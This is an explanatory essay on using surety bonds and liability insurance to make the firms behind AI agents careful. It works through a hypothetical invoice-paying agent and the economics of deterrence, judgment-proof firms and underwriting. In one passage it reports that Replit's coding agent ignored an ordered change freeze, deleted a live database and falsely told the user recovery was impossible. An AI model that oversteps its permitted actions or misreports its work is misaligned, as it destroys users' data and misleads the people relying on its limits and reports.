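# Bonds and liability insurance as safety mechanisms for AI agents that act for others

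## What are bonds and liability insurance, and why consider them for AI agents?

A surety bond is a third party's promise to pay a client, up to a fixed sum, if the person or firm the client has hired fails in its duty. Liability insurance pays what a policyholder owes for harming others. Builders, executors of wills and freight brokers commonly carry one or the other. In the last few years, researchers and insurers have begun to ask whether bonds and insurance could also cover AI agents, which are AI systems that plan and take actions, such as paying a bill or changing software, with little or no human review of each step.

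Both instruments help people who delegate work they cannot judge themselves. A client who lacks the skill to do electrical wiring also cannot judge an electrician's wiring behind a finished wall. A fault may show up years later, when the electrician has retired or gone bankrupt. The client can sue, but will recover nothing from an electrician with no money, and the threat of a lawsuit does little to make such an electrician careful. A third party that will have to pay for faults has a reason to check the electrician before the work starts, and it still has money when a fault appears.

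### A firm whose agent pays invoices

Suppose a firm offers small businesses an AI agent that pays their invoices. For one client, a wholesale bakery, the agent reads emailed invoices, compares them with the bakery's orders and pays them from the bakery's bank account. The firm is the operator. It built the agent, connected it to the bank and chose which payments go out without a human's approval. It rents the language model inside the agent from a model provider, such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google.

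Suppose a fraudster posing as the flour supplier sends new bank details to the bakery's invoice address. The agent accepts them and pays the fraudster $60,000 over two months. The bakery finds out when the real supplier asks why it hasn't been paid.

The supplier delivered the flour and can demand its money from the bakery, whatever the agent did. The bakery can try to recover the money from the operator by arguing that the operator broke its contract or was careless. The operator may want to recover it in turn from the model provider, but Xu, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable*, observe that providers often disclaim consequential damages, the losses that follow from a product's failure, and that users end up without compensation. The bakery has no contract with the provider, so to sue it, the bakery would probably have to prove carelessness or a defective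 product, with little access to the evidence. If the operator is a start-up with a few months' cash, the bakery is likely to bear much of the $60,000 loss.

Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026) argue in *Underwriting the Agent Economy* that the firms that build agents, the businesses that use them and the model providers all need two kinds of cover. First-party cover pays for damage to the policyholder's own money, data or systems, and liability cover pays others' claims against the policyholder. The stolen $60,000 is a first-party loss for the bakery and, if the bakery's claim is valid, a liability for the operator. They also cite a survey in which over 90% of business leaders wanted insurance tailored to advanced AI. Trout works for a company that sells such insurance, so that figure comes from an interested party.

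The bakery's owner could avoid the problem by approving every payment personally, but would then do much of the work the agent is meant to save. Xu and colleagues make this economic argument for insurance. They consider an agent worth running on its own when the expected benefit exceeds the sum of the premium, the cost of controls and the remaining risk. By that measure, insurance isn't worth buying if it costs more than the human review it replaces.

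### Who pays in the end

Suppose the operator had posted a $100,000 bond in the bakery's favour. The three parties would be the operator, who is bonded, the bakery, which the bond protects, and the surety, usually an insurance company. Once the bakery proved its claim, the surety would pay the $60,000. The surety owes at most the amount stated in the bond, which the Federal Acquisition Regulation's *28.001 Definitions*, part of the US government's purchasing rules, calls the "penal sum". On a building site, the surety can also give the contractor money or technical help to finish the job, or bring in a replacement, according to *Surety bonds are an essential risk management tool*, a guide from the SFAA, the American surety companies' trade association.

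After paying a claim, the surety bills the operator. Shahinian and Kantar, in *Bond, Contractual and Statutory Provisions and the General Agreement of Indemnity*, a chapter of an American Bar Association manual, treat this right to repayment as central to the difference between a bond and an insurance policy. Before issuing a bond, the surety makes the bonded party sign an indemnity agreement. If a few people own the company, they usually have to sign too, and sureties also want their spouses' signatures because some owners keep their assets in a spouse's name. The agreement typically lets the surety demand collateral once a claim arrives and recover any payment it made in good faith, even if the bonded party turns out not to have owed it. A surety therefore expects to lose nothing, much like a bank that has guaranteed a loan. Its main risk is that none of the signers will have the money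 to repay it.

With liability insurance, the operator pays a premium, and if the bakery makes a valid claim, the insurer pays it and cannot ask the operator for the money back. Insurers can afford this because they collect premiums from many policyholders and expect only some of them to have claims. According to guidance from the State of Nevada, insurers calculate premiums from expected losses, while sureties try to prevent loss by vetting the contractor first.

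Two terms in the policy decide how much of a given loss the insurer takes. The deductible is the first slice, which the policyholder pays. The limit is the most that the insurer will pay. For a loss *S*, a deductible *D* and a limit *C*, and leaving aside any further share that the policyholder keeps, the insurer's payment is

min(max(*S* − *D*, 0), *C*).

With a deductible of $10,000 and a limit of $250,000, the insurer pays $50,000 of the bakery's loss and the operator pays $10,000. If the same forged email also causes losses for other clients, and the policy treats them all as one loss of $400,000, the insurer pays $250,000 and the operator owes the remaining $150,000. Insurers and sureties buy reinsurance, which is insurance against their own large losses.

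Cover of this kind can make people less careful because someone else bears the loss, a problem economists call moral hazard. An operator that expects to pay only the deductible has less reason to pay for a second check on changed bank details than one that would have to pay the whole $60,000. A bond gives the operator more reason to be careful because it has to repay everything, but the bond may make the bakery less careful about reading its bank statements.

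Adverse selection concerns who buys the cover. Suppose half of all invoice agents cause losses of $5,000 a year on average and the other half $40,000, and the insurer cannot tell them apart. It has to charge at least the average, $22,500. Operators of the better agents find this a bad bargain and leave, which raises the average loss among the rest, and the insurer ends up charging $40,000 to cover only the worst. The main defence is underwriting, the work of deciding whether to cover an applicant, on what terms and at what price. Xu and colleagues simulated an agent product without underwriting, where every customer paid the same price. Those with little at stake overpaid by $17,000 to $20,000 for each task, while customers who used the agent for financial work received a hidden subsidy of up to $55,000. The dollar amounts mean little because the portfolio was synthetic, but the direction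 of the effect is believable. The invoice firm would be among those subsidised until the customers who were overpaying left.

### Bonds for people who handle other people's affairs

Several kinds of bond already exist for those who act on someone else's behalf. A performance bond protects a client if a contractor fails to fulfil a contract. A probate bond protects heirs against the executor or administrator of an estate, who in California must generally file one before the court lets them act, according to Lake County News' *Estate Planning*. A freight broker in the United States must have $75,000 of security, and the Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration suspends any broker who falls below that sum and does not make up the shortfall within seven days (FMCSA's *Broker and Freight Forwarder Financial Responsibility Rule Overview and Compliance Requirements*). A fidelity bond covers theft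 and other dishonesty by people who handle money. For pension funds, it must equal at least 10% of what the person handled in the previous year, usually up to $500,000, according to the U.S. Department of Labor's *Protect Your Employee Benefit Plan With An ERISA Fidelity Bond*.

The fidelity bond fits the invoice agent badly, even though it seems the most suitable option because the Department of Labor counts authority to disburse money as handling it. The bond covers fraud and dishonesty, whereas an agent that accepts a forged email has made a mistake. When the handler is a company, the requirement applies to the natural persons who handle the funds, and it is hard to say who they are when software sends the payment. The word "bond" also doesn't reliably indicate who bears the loss, since the Department describes this one as a type of insurance.

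### Two failures

In November 2022 Jake Moffatt's grandmother died, and Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. The chatbot replied that passengers who had already travelled could claim the reduced fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue. The airline's actual policy, on a page linked from the answer, did not allow claims after travel. Moffatt bought two last-minute tickets, applied for the reduced fare within a week and exchanged emails with the airline over the winter. One of its representatives conceded that the chatbot had used "misleading words".

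The dispute went to British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which decides small claims. Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, tribunal member Rivers (2024) took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called it "a remarkable submission". Rivers found that the chatbot was part of Air Canada's website and that the airline was responsible for everything on it. Rivers also found that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and ordered it to pay $650.88 in damages, or $812.02 with interest and fees.

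A small-claims decision does not bind other courts, and Air Canada did not tell the tribunal what kind of system the chatbot was. The airline was both client and operator, because the chatbot acted on its behalf and on its website. Moffatt was a third party, much like the flour supplier. Air Canada bore the loss as the firm that had deployed the chatbot. This took fifteen months, even though the airline was easy to find and could obviously pay.

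The second case has a separate client and operator. Replit sells an AI coding agent, and in July 2025 Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, a community for software businesses, was using it to build an app. Lemkin had ordered a freeze on all changes, but according to SaaStr, the agent kept changing code despite eleven warnings in capital letters. It then deleted the live database, with records on 1,206 executives and more than 1,190 companies, and told Lemkin that recovery was impossible. This was false, and a client who relied on it would have given up on the data. Lemkin got the data back, and The Stack pointed out that Replit's introductory documentation already described a rollback that covered database changes.

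SaaStr blames the platform's design as much as the agent. An app's test and live versions shared one database, so the agent could destroy real records while it experimented. Fortune (2025) reports that Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion "unacceptable" and announced separate databases, better rollback and a planning-only mode for the agent. According to Replit's current documentation, the agent reads the live database through a read-only copy.

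Publicity seems to have prompted Replit's changes. Lemkin posted about the deletion on X, the press covered it, and Replit announced the changes within 72 hours. A bakery that has lost $60,000 cannot count on that kind of attention. If a surety or an insurer had to pay the bakery's claim, the operator would hear about it even without publicity.

### The agent owns nothing

A builder who has signed an indemnity agreement can lose their house over bad work. This threat works because the person who signs usually runs the job too. An AI agent has no house, savings or licence to lose, and nobody can fine it. After the deletion, Replit's agent produced an apology for a "catastrophic failure". An apology from a contractor who hopes for more work is at least some evidence of future care, but one from a program with nothing at stake is not. Some researchers propose attaching a stake to each agent,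 but someone else would still have to put up the money.

So the financial pressure falls on the operator, who must then change the agent. The invoice firm can cap payments, require a phone call before the agent accepts new bank details, test the agent on forged invoices or rent a different model. None of this depends on the agent having any interest in money. A change can also reach every client at once, whereas a builder who learns from a mistake improves only one crew. For example, SaaStr reports that Replit planned to move existing apps to separate databases automatically.

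However, an operator only partly controls its agent. Lemkin's eleven warnings did not stop the agent, so instructions alone look like a weak safeguard. Removing the agent's permission to alter the live database is a much stronger one, but an agent that pays invoices needs permission to make payments. How it acts within its permissions depends heavily on the model, which belongs to a provider that has often disclaimed liability for the loss. A high premium or a bill from the surety gives the invoice firm reason to restrict or replace that model. This puts pressure on the provider only if enough operators switch to other providers.

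## How does money at stake change what a contractor does?

The invoice firm has to spend money to keep its promises to the bakery. Suppose the contract requires an employee to phone the supplier whenever an email gives new bank details, and the calls cost the firm $2,000 a year in wages. The bakery doesn't see these calls, and if the firm stopped making them, the bakery would have perhaps a one in ten chance of finding out. How much must the firm stand to lose if caught before it is better off making the calls?

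### How large a bond must be

*Law Enforcement, Malfeasance, and Compensation of Enforcers* (Becker and Stigler, 1974) examines a similar problem among officials who might take bribes. A government can pay officials enough that they would lose money if dismissed, and recover the extra cost by charging them an entrance fee. An official who has paid the fee has in effect posted a bond, and gets it back by staying honest.

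Let *g* be what a contractor gains from misconduct, *p* the chance that the client detects it and *B* the sum the contractor then forfeits. A contractor who behaves well gets the whole bond back. One who misbehaves gains *g* and loses *pB* on average. Misconduct therefore stops paying when

*pB* ≥ *g*, or *B* ≥ *g*/*p*.

The firm gains $2,000 (*g*) by skipping the phone calls, and the bakery has a 0.1 chance (*p*) of finding out, so the bond must be at least *g*/*p*, or $20,000. With a $5,000 bond, the firm would lose $500 on average by skipping the calls and still come out $1,500 ahead. The bond has to be far larger than the gain because most misconduct goes unnoticed. If the bakery had only a one in a hundred chance of finding out, the bond would have to be $200,000. *Workers' Trust Funds and the Logic of Wage Profiles* (Akerlof and Katz, 1989) derives the same ratio for employees who might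 shirk.

Economists also call such a pledge a hostage, a term Oliver Williamson used in 1983 and Raub (2009) takes up in *Commitments by hostage posting*. A firm that intends to make the calls expects to lose nothing on a $20,000 bond, while one that intends to skip them expects to lose $2,000 a year. A firm's willingness to post the bond therefore helps the bakery judge which kind of firm it is, which makes adverse selection less of a problem.

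Taken literally, the rule implies that a client should demand an enormous bond and hardly check at all, because checking costs money and a larger bond costs nothing as long as everyone behaves. Dickens, Katz and colleagues (1989), in *Employee Crime and the Monitoring Puzzle*, show that this would be the cheapest policy for an employer in a simple model. Real employers check far more than that. In 1983 about 7% of American private-sector workers outside farming were supervisors or inspectors, and firms looked at every expense claim when they could have spot-checked a few and punished cheats severely. Dickens and colleagues conclude that something must limit the size of bonds, most plausibly the law and the resentment that harsh penalties cause among workers. Resentment probably matters less between a software firm and a bakery than between an employer and its staff.

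American and English courts generally refuse to enforce a contract term that fixes damages well above the actual loss, because they regard it as a penalty. A surety bond stays within this limit because it covers only proven losses. The bond rule, however, assumes that the firm forfeits the whole $20,000 as soon as the bakery learns about the missing calls. If the bakery learns about them before any fraud has happened, it has lost little and can claim little. A surety bond therefore deters corner-cutting less than the formula implies, unless the corner-cutting also leads to a large, provable loss.

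### When the harm exceeds what the firm owns

Many losses from an invoice agent will be accidents, which can happen even to a careful firm. Care only makes them less likely, so *p* in the bond rule has to become the amount by which care reduces the chance of a loss.

Suppose there is a 2% chance each year that a flaw in the agent lets a fraudster empty many clients' accounts at once, causing $10 million of harm. If the firm spends $60,000 a year testing the agent on forged invoices, the chance falls to 1%. Testing then prevents an average of $100,000 of harm a year (1% of $10 million), which is more than it costs, so it is worth doing.

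The firm, however, owns only $1 million. If the accounts are emptied, it loses that $1 million and goes bankrupt, and other people bear the remaining $9 million loss. Testing would cost the firm $60,000 and save it only 1% of $1 million, or $10,000, so it skips the tests.

Economists call a firm judgment-proof when it has too few assets to pay for the harm it may cause. In *The Judgment Proof Problem*, Shavell (1986) gives the example of someone with $30,000 who treats a $100,000 liability exactly like a $30,000 one. In his model, people with very few assets take no care, and above that level care increases with wealth.

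Being judgment-proof also distorts a firm's decision to enter a business. Without testing, the invoice agent causes an average of $200,000 of harm a year, but the firm bears only $20,000 of it. A product that earned $50,000 a year before these losses would still make the firm $30,000, even though it cost everyone else $180,000. Shavell's example is an electric utility with $100 million in assets that builds a nuclear plant that could cause billions in losses.

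The invoice firm would pay $60,000 for testing if it had at least $6 million to lose, because testing would reduce its expected loss by 1% of that amount. This assumes that it must pay for any harm it causes, a rule called strict liability. If it had to pay only when it had been negligent, testing would free it from liability and save it an expected 2% of what it had at stake, so $3 million would be enough. Shavell finds in general that a negligence rule gives people with few assets a stronger reason to take care. The firm must still be able to count on a court to recognise adequate testing, and it is not obvious what adequate testing of an AI agent would be.

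A surety bond helps only a little in this example, because the firm has to repay the surety and still has only $1 million. If the owners have signed the indemnity agreement and own another $2 million, $3 million is at stake and testing saves them $30,000. That is half the saving they would need to justify testing under strict liability. The surety would be left with most of a $10 million claim, so it would have good reason to insist on testing before issuing a bond that large.

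Wealth doesn't guarantee care either. In *Upgrading the Theory of Tort Law Failures*, Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan distinguish injurers who can't pay from injurers who aren't caught, two problems that earlier writers had treated as one. Suppose the invoice firm had $10 million, but clients could trace only half of these disasters to its agent. Testing would save the firm only $50,000 a year on average, so it would still skip the tests.

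### What insurance does to care

Suppose the firm buys a liability policy that covers the whole $10 million. Before the insurer's expenses and profit, the premium should be $200,000 a year without testing and $100,000 with it. If the insurer can verify the tests and lowers the premium to match, the firm spends $60,000 on testing to save $100,000 on insurance. It then has the same reason to test as a firm that could pay for all the harm itself.

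A flat premium has the opposite effect. The firm saves nothing by testing, and because the policy covers everything, it no longer risks even its own $1 million. An insurer that expects this will charge the full $200,000, even if the firm is careful. In Shavell's 1986 model, compulsory full insurance leads firms to take the right amount of care when insurers can observe care, and none when they cannot.

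A policy can change the firm's behaviour without covering all $10 million. *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance* (Shavell, 2005) shows that if premiums reflect care, the policyholder's behaviour depends on its remaining assets plus the cover. The invoice firm would therefore test once this sum reached $6 million, which would take a policy of slightly more than $5 million.

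Partial cover with a flat premium can still reduce care. Suppose a firm with $1 million pays $100,000 for $5 million of cover. A $10 million disaster would bankrupt it with or without the policy, so the cover does not protect the firm's own money. But after paying the premium, the firm has only $900,000 left to lose, which gives it less reason to take care. Shavell calls this premium-related moral hazard, to distinguish it from the usual kind.

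Insurance makes a firm more careful only as far as the insurer can observe its care, and some kinds of care are much easier to observe than others. Shavell's 1986 paper contrasts safety devices, whose installation an insurer can often verify cheaply, with behaviour such as how well a utility trains its nuclear plant operators. For the invoice agent, a payment cap built into the software resembles a safety device. An insurer would find it much harder to see how thoroughly engineers retest the agent after the model provider updates the model. Fear that insurance would make people careless once led some countries to prevent the sale of liability insurance, and the Soviet Union still barred it when Shavell was writing. Economic models cannot show how well insurers observe care in practice, so that question requires field studies.

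### Why a law might require cover

A judgment-proof firm has little reason to buy this insurance voluntarily, because $180,000 of the $200,000 premium would pay for losses that would otherwise fall on other people. A firm that cared only about its average profit would buy none. A risk-averse firm might buy some, but in Shavell's 1986 model even such a firm buys none when its assets are low enough. The firms that could do the most harm relative to their assets are therefore the least likely to insure. Many laws require drivers to carry liability insurance, and Shavell's 2005 paper also cites financial requirements for hauling hazardous waste and for construction.

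Compulsory insurance can help even when the insurer cannot observe how careful a firm is. A firm that would earn $50,000 a year from its invoice agent will not pay $200,000 to insure it, so it will drop the product. The requirement improves firms' decisions about whether to enter the business, though it may make those that do enter less careful. A law could instead require every firm to own a minimum amount of assets. That would keep out the poorest firms without making the others less careful, and Shavell finds that it sometimes works better than compulsory insurance when insurers cannot observe care. When they can, the best insurance requirement always works better than the best asset requirement in the model.

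The conclusions also depend on Shavell's assumption that care makes an accident less likely. A payment cap instead makes the loss smaller. *Minimum Asset and Liability Insurance Requirements on Judgment-Proof Individuals* (Kim and Koh, 2019) reworks the model for care that reduces the loss and finds that a complete ban on judgment-proof people taking part in the activity can be best.

The argument against compulsion is also serious. If the people a firm harms are its own customers, and they know the risks, they will pay more for a safer product, which gives the firm a reason to be careful without any requirement. Shavell (2005) concludes that requirements tend to do more harm than good in such cases. This argument is weaker for the bakery, which is a customer but cannot tell a well-tested invoice agent from a badly tested one, and so cannot choose to pay more for the safer one. It is also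 weaker for the flour supplier, which never chose the agent. The case for compulsory AI cover is therefore stronger where the harm falls on outsiders or on clients who cannot judge the agent.

### Good contractors who lack cash

Any requirement to put up money favours those who already have it. A careful start-up may be unable to set aside $20,000 for every client, while a careless but well-funded competitor can. Shavell made a similar point in 1986 about a chemical plant that could cause losses of several million dollars but causes only about $100,000 on average. Requiring its owner to have $2 million would exclude people willing to pay for all the harm they could expect to cause.

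A contractor with money at stake can pay someone else to cover its liabilities. An example from Shavell's 2005 paper, put here in thousands of dollars, shows how much difference this can make. An activity has a 10% chance of causing $100,000 of harm, however careful people are. One-third of those who want to take it up would gain $15,000, and the rest would gain $5,000. Since the expected harm is $10,000, only the first group should go ahead.

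An asset requirement would have to be $50,000 for the second group to expect to lose as much as it gained, and this would also exclude everyone in the first group with less than that. Full insurance costs $10,000, which is enough to discourage the second group but lets anyone in the first group who has $10,000 take part. The example favours insurance because taking care makes no difference in it, but it shows why a premium can be a much lower barrier than a deposit.

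A contractor with a surety bond usually doesn't have to put down a deposit. But a surety that worries about repayment may refuse a capable start-up whose owners have no property, or demand collateral they don't have. Shavell notes that firms, unlike individuals, may be able to borrow against future profits. A start-up with signed customers and a willing lender could do this, but many have neither.

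A client can also build up a bond gradually by holding back part of each payment. If the bakery kept $500 a month from the firm's fee, it would have $20,000 after 40 months. At first, however, the firm would have almost nothing to lose. Akerlof and Katz show that for this reason deferred wages cannot fully replace an up-front bond for employees. They suggest that employers start new workers in jobs that are easy to monitor and give them more responsibility as their deferred pay accumulates. Similarly, the bakery could approve every payment itself at first and raise the agent's limit as the fund grows. This would mean more work for the bakery in the early months, but it would give a good firm that cannot afford an up-front bond a chance to prove itself.

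### Clients who make false claims

A bond can also tempt the client to cheat, because once the bakery holds $20,000 of the firm's money, it can gain by inventing a breach. Sending the forfeited money elsewhere, as baseball teams do when they give players' fines to charity, does not fully remove the problem. Dickens and colleagues point out that an employer could still threaten to declare a worker's bond forfeit to get longer hours or lower pay. The bakery could use the same threat to demand a discount.

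The usual solution is for a surety to hold the money instead of the client. This helps a good deal, because the client cannot simply keep the money, and a surety that paid every doubtful claim would soon lose customers. But a surety can usually bill the contractor even for a claim that turns out to be unfounded, so it may prefer to settle a weak claim rather than fight it. The contractor's best protection is an independent way to decide disputes, along with records that both sides accept. For an agent that pays invoices, those records would include the email it received, the bank details it compared and the payment it made.

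Dickens and colleagues doubt that fear of false claims explains why employers so rarely ask for bonds. If it did, large firms with good reputations should be able to hold bonds that small firms could not, and so pay lower wages, but large firms pay higher wages. This evidence is indirect and comes from employment, but it suggests that distrust of the bondholder is seldom the main obstacle.

### Reputation instead of a bond

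Ritter and Taylor (1997), in *Economic Models of Employee Motivation*, describe jobs that require an explicit bond as extremely rare. Most employees already have a job to lose, and a contractor with regular clients similarly has their business to lose. If the bakery's account brings the invoice firm $2,000 of profit a year and the firm expects to keep it indefinitely, the account is worth $20,000 at an interest rate of 10%. The threat of losing it deters the firm from skipping the phone calls as effectively as a $20,000 bond, and nobody has to draft a bond or dispute a claim.

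The threat of losing future business works only if the client can carry it out. Dickens and colleagues observe that firms renting out cars, bicycles and video cassettes take deposits, partly because they cannot easily refuse to rent again to customers who misuse the goods. Landlords expect to deal with the same tenant for years, and often charge less than the market rent so that the tenant has something to lose.

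The landlord's cheap rent also shows that reputation costs money. A contractor who earns no more from this client than from the next one loses nothing by being dismissed. Akerlof and Katz calculate how much extra an employer without bonds must pay over a worker's career to prevent shirking. In their basic model, this is *g*/*p*, the same amount as the bond, but the employer now provides the money. So reputation is cheaper for the client mainly when the contractor already has profits to protect, for instance because other clients would hear about the misconduct and leave too.

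A new firm has few such profits, and a firm about to close has none. Even an established firm can lose only what its future business is worth. Suppose the invoice firm's future profits are worth $3 million today, on top of its $1 million in assets. A disaster that emptied its clients' accounts would then cost it $4 million. Testing would save it $40,000 a year on average, which is still $20,000 less than the tests cost.

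## How do sureties and insurers screen, price and discipline the people they back?

Suppose a town wants a new roof on its school and will hire only a builder who can supply a performance bond. A roofing company that wants the $2 million job first goes to a bond producer, a broker who specialises in surety bonds and helps prepare the file that the surety will read.

### The surety's file on a builder

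Much of the file is financial. NASBP's *Answers to 51 Questions Small Contractors Ask About Bonding* (2024), a guide from the American bond producers' trade association, lists three years of accounts, bank loan agreements, the owner's personal finances and a schedule of unfinished work. In *Surety Prequalification Goes Beyond Three Cs* (2021), the construction lawyers Zisa and Frost explain that sureties keep comparing a builder's forecast profit on each job with its actual profit. A roofer that regularly forecasts a 10% profit and earns 4% probably underestimates its costs, and a large enough mistake could bankrupt it halfway through the school roof.

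The surety also asks past clients, subcontractors, suppliers and lenders about the company, and may ask the roofer to explain any contract that a client terminated. It reads the résumés of key employees, asks how the business would continue without them, and checks that the new job resembles work the roofer has done before.

Even a builder with a good file can take on too much work, so the surety limits both the largest single job and the total value of all jobs. NASBP explains that the total includes jobs without bonds and pending bids, because they all draw on the same cash and crews. Construction Magazine's rule of thumb is a limit of about $2 million for a builder with in-house accounts, and $3 million if an outside accountant has compiled them. A roofer with in-house accounts and another $500,000 job under way would probably be over its limit. The magazine's writer has also seen a builder's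 limit fall by $4–5 million because of an $800,000 lawsuit that the builder expected to win. Some sureties have programmes for new companies that rely on the owners' personal credit scores, but nearly all set tight limits, according to Insurance Journal's *Advice From a Surety Underwriter to the Owner of a Start-Up* (2025).

The surety requires the roofing company's owners to sign the indemnity agreement because, by the time it pays a claim, the company is often insolvent and its creditors are dividing what little is left. One agreement covers every bond the surety issues for the company, along with the cost of investigating claims. The National Association of Surety Bond Producers (NASBP) warns that few sureties will negotiate the agreement's terms.

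Bond premiums range from less than 0.5% to 3% of the contract price, and a small builder with little experience can expect to pay 2–3%. The roofer would therefore pay $40,000 to $60,000. If the surety also wants a guarantee from the US Small Business Administration, or an outside company to control the job's money, the cost can rise by up to 1% of the contract price. Builders normally include these costs in their bids, so the town pays for the screening.

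Now suppose the roofer runs out of cash halfway through. The town still holds $900,000 of the contract price, but finishing the roof will cost $1.2 million. The surety should lend the roofer money to finish if it is competent and only short of cash, but hire a replacement if the work is bad. Depending on the wording of the bond, the surety may instead pay the town. In each case it has to cover a gap of about $300,000.

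A surety could collect much the same information about the firm that runs the invoice agent. The nearest equivalent to work in hand would be the total that the agent can pay out of all its clients' accounts, since a single flaw could affect all of them. But the surety would learn little from the firm's financial statements and references about how often the agent pays forged invoices.

### Why a surety expects to lose almost nothing

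At a rate of 2%, the surety earns $40,000 on the school roof. If it had to pay the full $2 million and recovered nothing, it would lose the premiums from 50 such jobs. A roofer with a 5% chance of causing a loss that large would have to pay $100,000, or 5% of the bond, just to cover the expected loss, and the usual maximum rate is 3%. The surety would probably turn this roofer down, as a bank would, unless the roofing company's owners had enough property to repay it. The Surety Information Office, an industry body, describes the premium as mainly a fee for checking the contractor.

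Sureties do lose some money on claims. American sureties' losses came to 20.5% of premiums in the first nine months of 2025, down from 24.9% a year earlier, according to figures from the insurance rating agency AM Best in Risk & Insurance's *Surety Insurers Hit Record Profits, But Federal Infrastructure Boom Nears End*. At that ratio, the expected loss on a $40,000 premium is about $8,200. State figures vary more. The South Dakota Department of Labor and Regulation lists ratios of 10–13% for the state's three largest sureties in 2025, and minus 61% for another, which can happen when a surety recovers old losses or lowers its estimates of them. Federal infrastructure spending kept builders busy during this period, and losses would probably be higher in a construction slump.

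Liability insurers pool their policyholders' losses, so they can accept applicants who are quite likely to make a claim. American property and casualty insurers as a whole spent 92.9% of their premiums on claims and expenses in 2025, according to Verisk's *Limited catastrophe impacts supported P&C underwriting profitability*. The surety loss ratio leaves out expenses, so the gap between the two businesses is smaller than it appears. Still, an insurer has to know the average loss for each kind of policyholder, while a surety mostly has to decide whether to trust the particular applicant.

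### What an insurer does before a loss

When the invoice firm applies for liability insurance, the insurer might ask on the application form whether an employee phones the supplier each time an email gives new bank details. Some insurers also inspect applicants. Pollution insurers, for example, send engineers to look at how a landfill's owner built it and disposes of waste. An inspector could send an invoice agent forged invoices and read its payment logs.

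The insurer then bases the price on features that affect the risk. Car insurers often take 20% off for a hidden transmitter that helps police find a stolen car, according to a Cato Institute article by the law professors Omri Ben-Shahar and Kyle Logue. Trout and colleagues report discounts of up to 25% on cyber insurance for firms with excellent security. Policyholders can weigh each discount against the cost of the precaution when deciding whether to take it. Some useful precautions earn no discount, however. According to *Regulation by Liability Insurance* (Baker and Swedloff, 2013), checking them may cost the insurer too much, or the insurer may lack the data to work out what they are worth.

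Contract terms, set in advance, leave part of any loss with the policyholder. Besides a deductible and a limit, some policies have coinsurance, under which the policyholder pays a percentage of every loss. Exclusions remove whole categories of loss, and most general liability policies exclude harm the policyholder expected or intended. Specialist environmental insurers generally exclude gradual pollution, because a factory is more likely to know about a slow leak than to foresee a sudden spill. An insurer could similarly exclude payments the agent makes after the invoice firm has learned of a flaw and left the agent running.

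Insurers also advise on preventing losses. Product liability insurers review designs and warning labels, and workers' compensation insurers coach employers on training. Baker and Swedloff point out that an insurer has more at stake in its advice than a consultant does, because the insurer pays if a covered loss occurs, whereas a client must prove negligence to recover money from a consultant.

Policyholders don't always want their insurer's advice. Baker and Swedloff retell a story from an official at a company that insured corporate directors against shareholder lawsuits. The official and a colleague sent a customer detailed recommendations, and the customer sent them back because it didn't want them in its files. Presumably it feared that a shareholder's lawyer would find them. The operator of an AI agent might feel the same way about a written list of the agent's known flaws.

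Earlier research summarised by Baker and Swedloff found that directors' insurers made little use of most of these tools. The insurers gave no discounts for specific precautions and did not make cover depend on them. The researchers' preferred explanation was that executives buy this insurance with shareholders' money and don't want an insurer interfering with their decisions. An insurer may therefore know how to reduce a risk but be unable to sell a policy that requires the buyer to do so.

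### What an insurer does after a loss

When the bakery claims its $60,000, the insurer usually takes over the legal defence and any settlement, because liability policies for small businesses generally give it exclusive control of both. Most policies also require the policyholder to take reasonable steps to limit a loss, so the invoice firm would have to stop the agent from sending more money to the fraudster or risk losing its cover. The insurer also learns in detail how the loss happened, and can use that information when it prices other policies.

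Verifying every answer on an application is expensive, so insurers accept many answers as true and check them closely only when a policyholder makes a claim. If the invoice firm wrote that it always phones suppliers but had stopped doing so, the insurer may be able to cancel the policy and refuse to pay. The Cato Institute article defends this practice as a cheap way to encourage honest answers, though it concedes that insurers can abuse it by asking vague questions. If the insurer refuses to pay and the invoice firm has no money, the bakery loses its compensation because of a false statement it never saw.

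At renewal, the insurer can raise the price to reflect the loss, a practice called experience rating. It can also add an exclusion, require a new control or decline to renew. A policyholder that expects a loss to lead to a higher price or non-renewal has a reason to be careful now. Non-renewal is a serious threat when clients or the law require cover, because it can force the business to close. If neither does, the invoice firm could carry on uninsured.

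### How safety standards become prices

An insurer can save much of the cost of inspecting each applicant if someone else has already tested the equipment. Electricity made such testing worthwhile for fire insurers in the 1890s. According to UL Research Institutes' *Our History*, an engineer named Merrill, who had worked at a world's fair lit by about 160,000 bulbs, set up a laboratory above a fire patrol station. It had two employees, $350 of equipment and modest support from two regional groups of fire insurers. He ran the first test on March 24, 1894, and the laboratory grew into Underwriters Laboratories (UL).

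UL wrote standards for electrical and fire safety equipment and certified products that met them. No law required certification, but according to Trout and colleagues, insurers, retailers and wholesale buyers came to treat the UL mark as a basic test of a product. Some standards later entered the law through building and electrical codes. In 1996, for instance, UL introduced a standard for a circuit breaker that detects dangerous electrical arcs, and the US electrical code required the device three years later.

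Unlike certification, which is pass or fail, a rating schedule produces a score that insurers can use to set different prices. The Insurance Services Office, which supplies data and standard policy wording to American insurers, scores towns on how well they can fight fires. According to *ISO Offers Free Services*, a page from MTAS, an advisory service for Tennessee towns, the fire department counts for 50% of the rating, water supply for 40% and alarm handling for 10%. A town can earn up to 5.5 extra points for efforts to reduce risk, for a maximum of 105.5.

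The score puts the town in a class from 1, the best, to 10. Verisk's *Frequently Asked Questions* reports that virtually all American insurers of homes and business property use these classes, and that fire insurance costs substantially less in a town with a good class. In Texas, an official in the state fire marshal's office approves or rejects proposed ratings and mediates complaints, according to the Texas Department of Insurance.

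A second schedule uses more than 1,200 pieces of data to grade how well a community adopts and enforces building codes. Homeowners can install sprinklers, but they cannot fix the town's water supply or hire its building inspectors. Ben-Shahar and Logue (2012) argue in *Outsourcing Regulation* that published ratings and higher premiums lead residents to press local officials for improvements. The invoice firm similarly depends on its model provider, although it can change providers more easily than a homeowner can move. Trout and colleagues propose a comparable score for AI agents, based on their safeguards, monitoring, test results and management.

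### Can insurers regulate better than the state?

Ben-Shahar and Logue conclude from examples like these that insurers can sometimes regulate safety better than governments. Courts see only the evidence the parties bring them, and agencies often inspect a small sample of what they regulate. Insurers also lose money when they misjudge a risk, whereas officials who set a poor standard don't pay for the accidents that follow.

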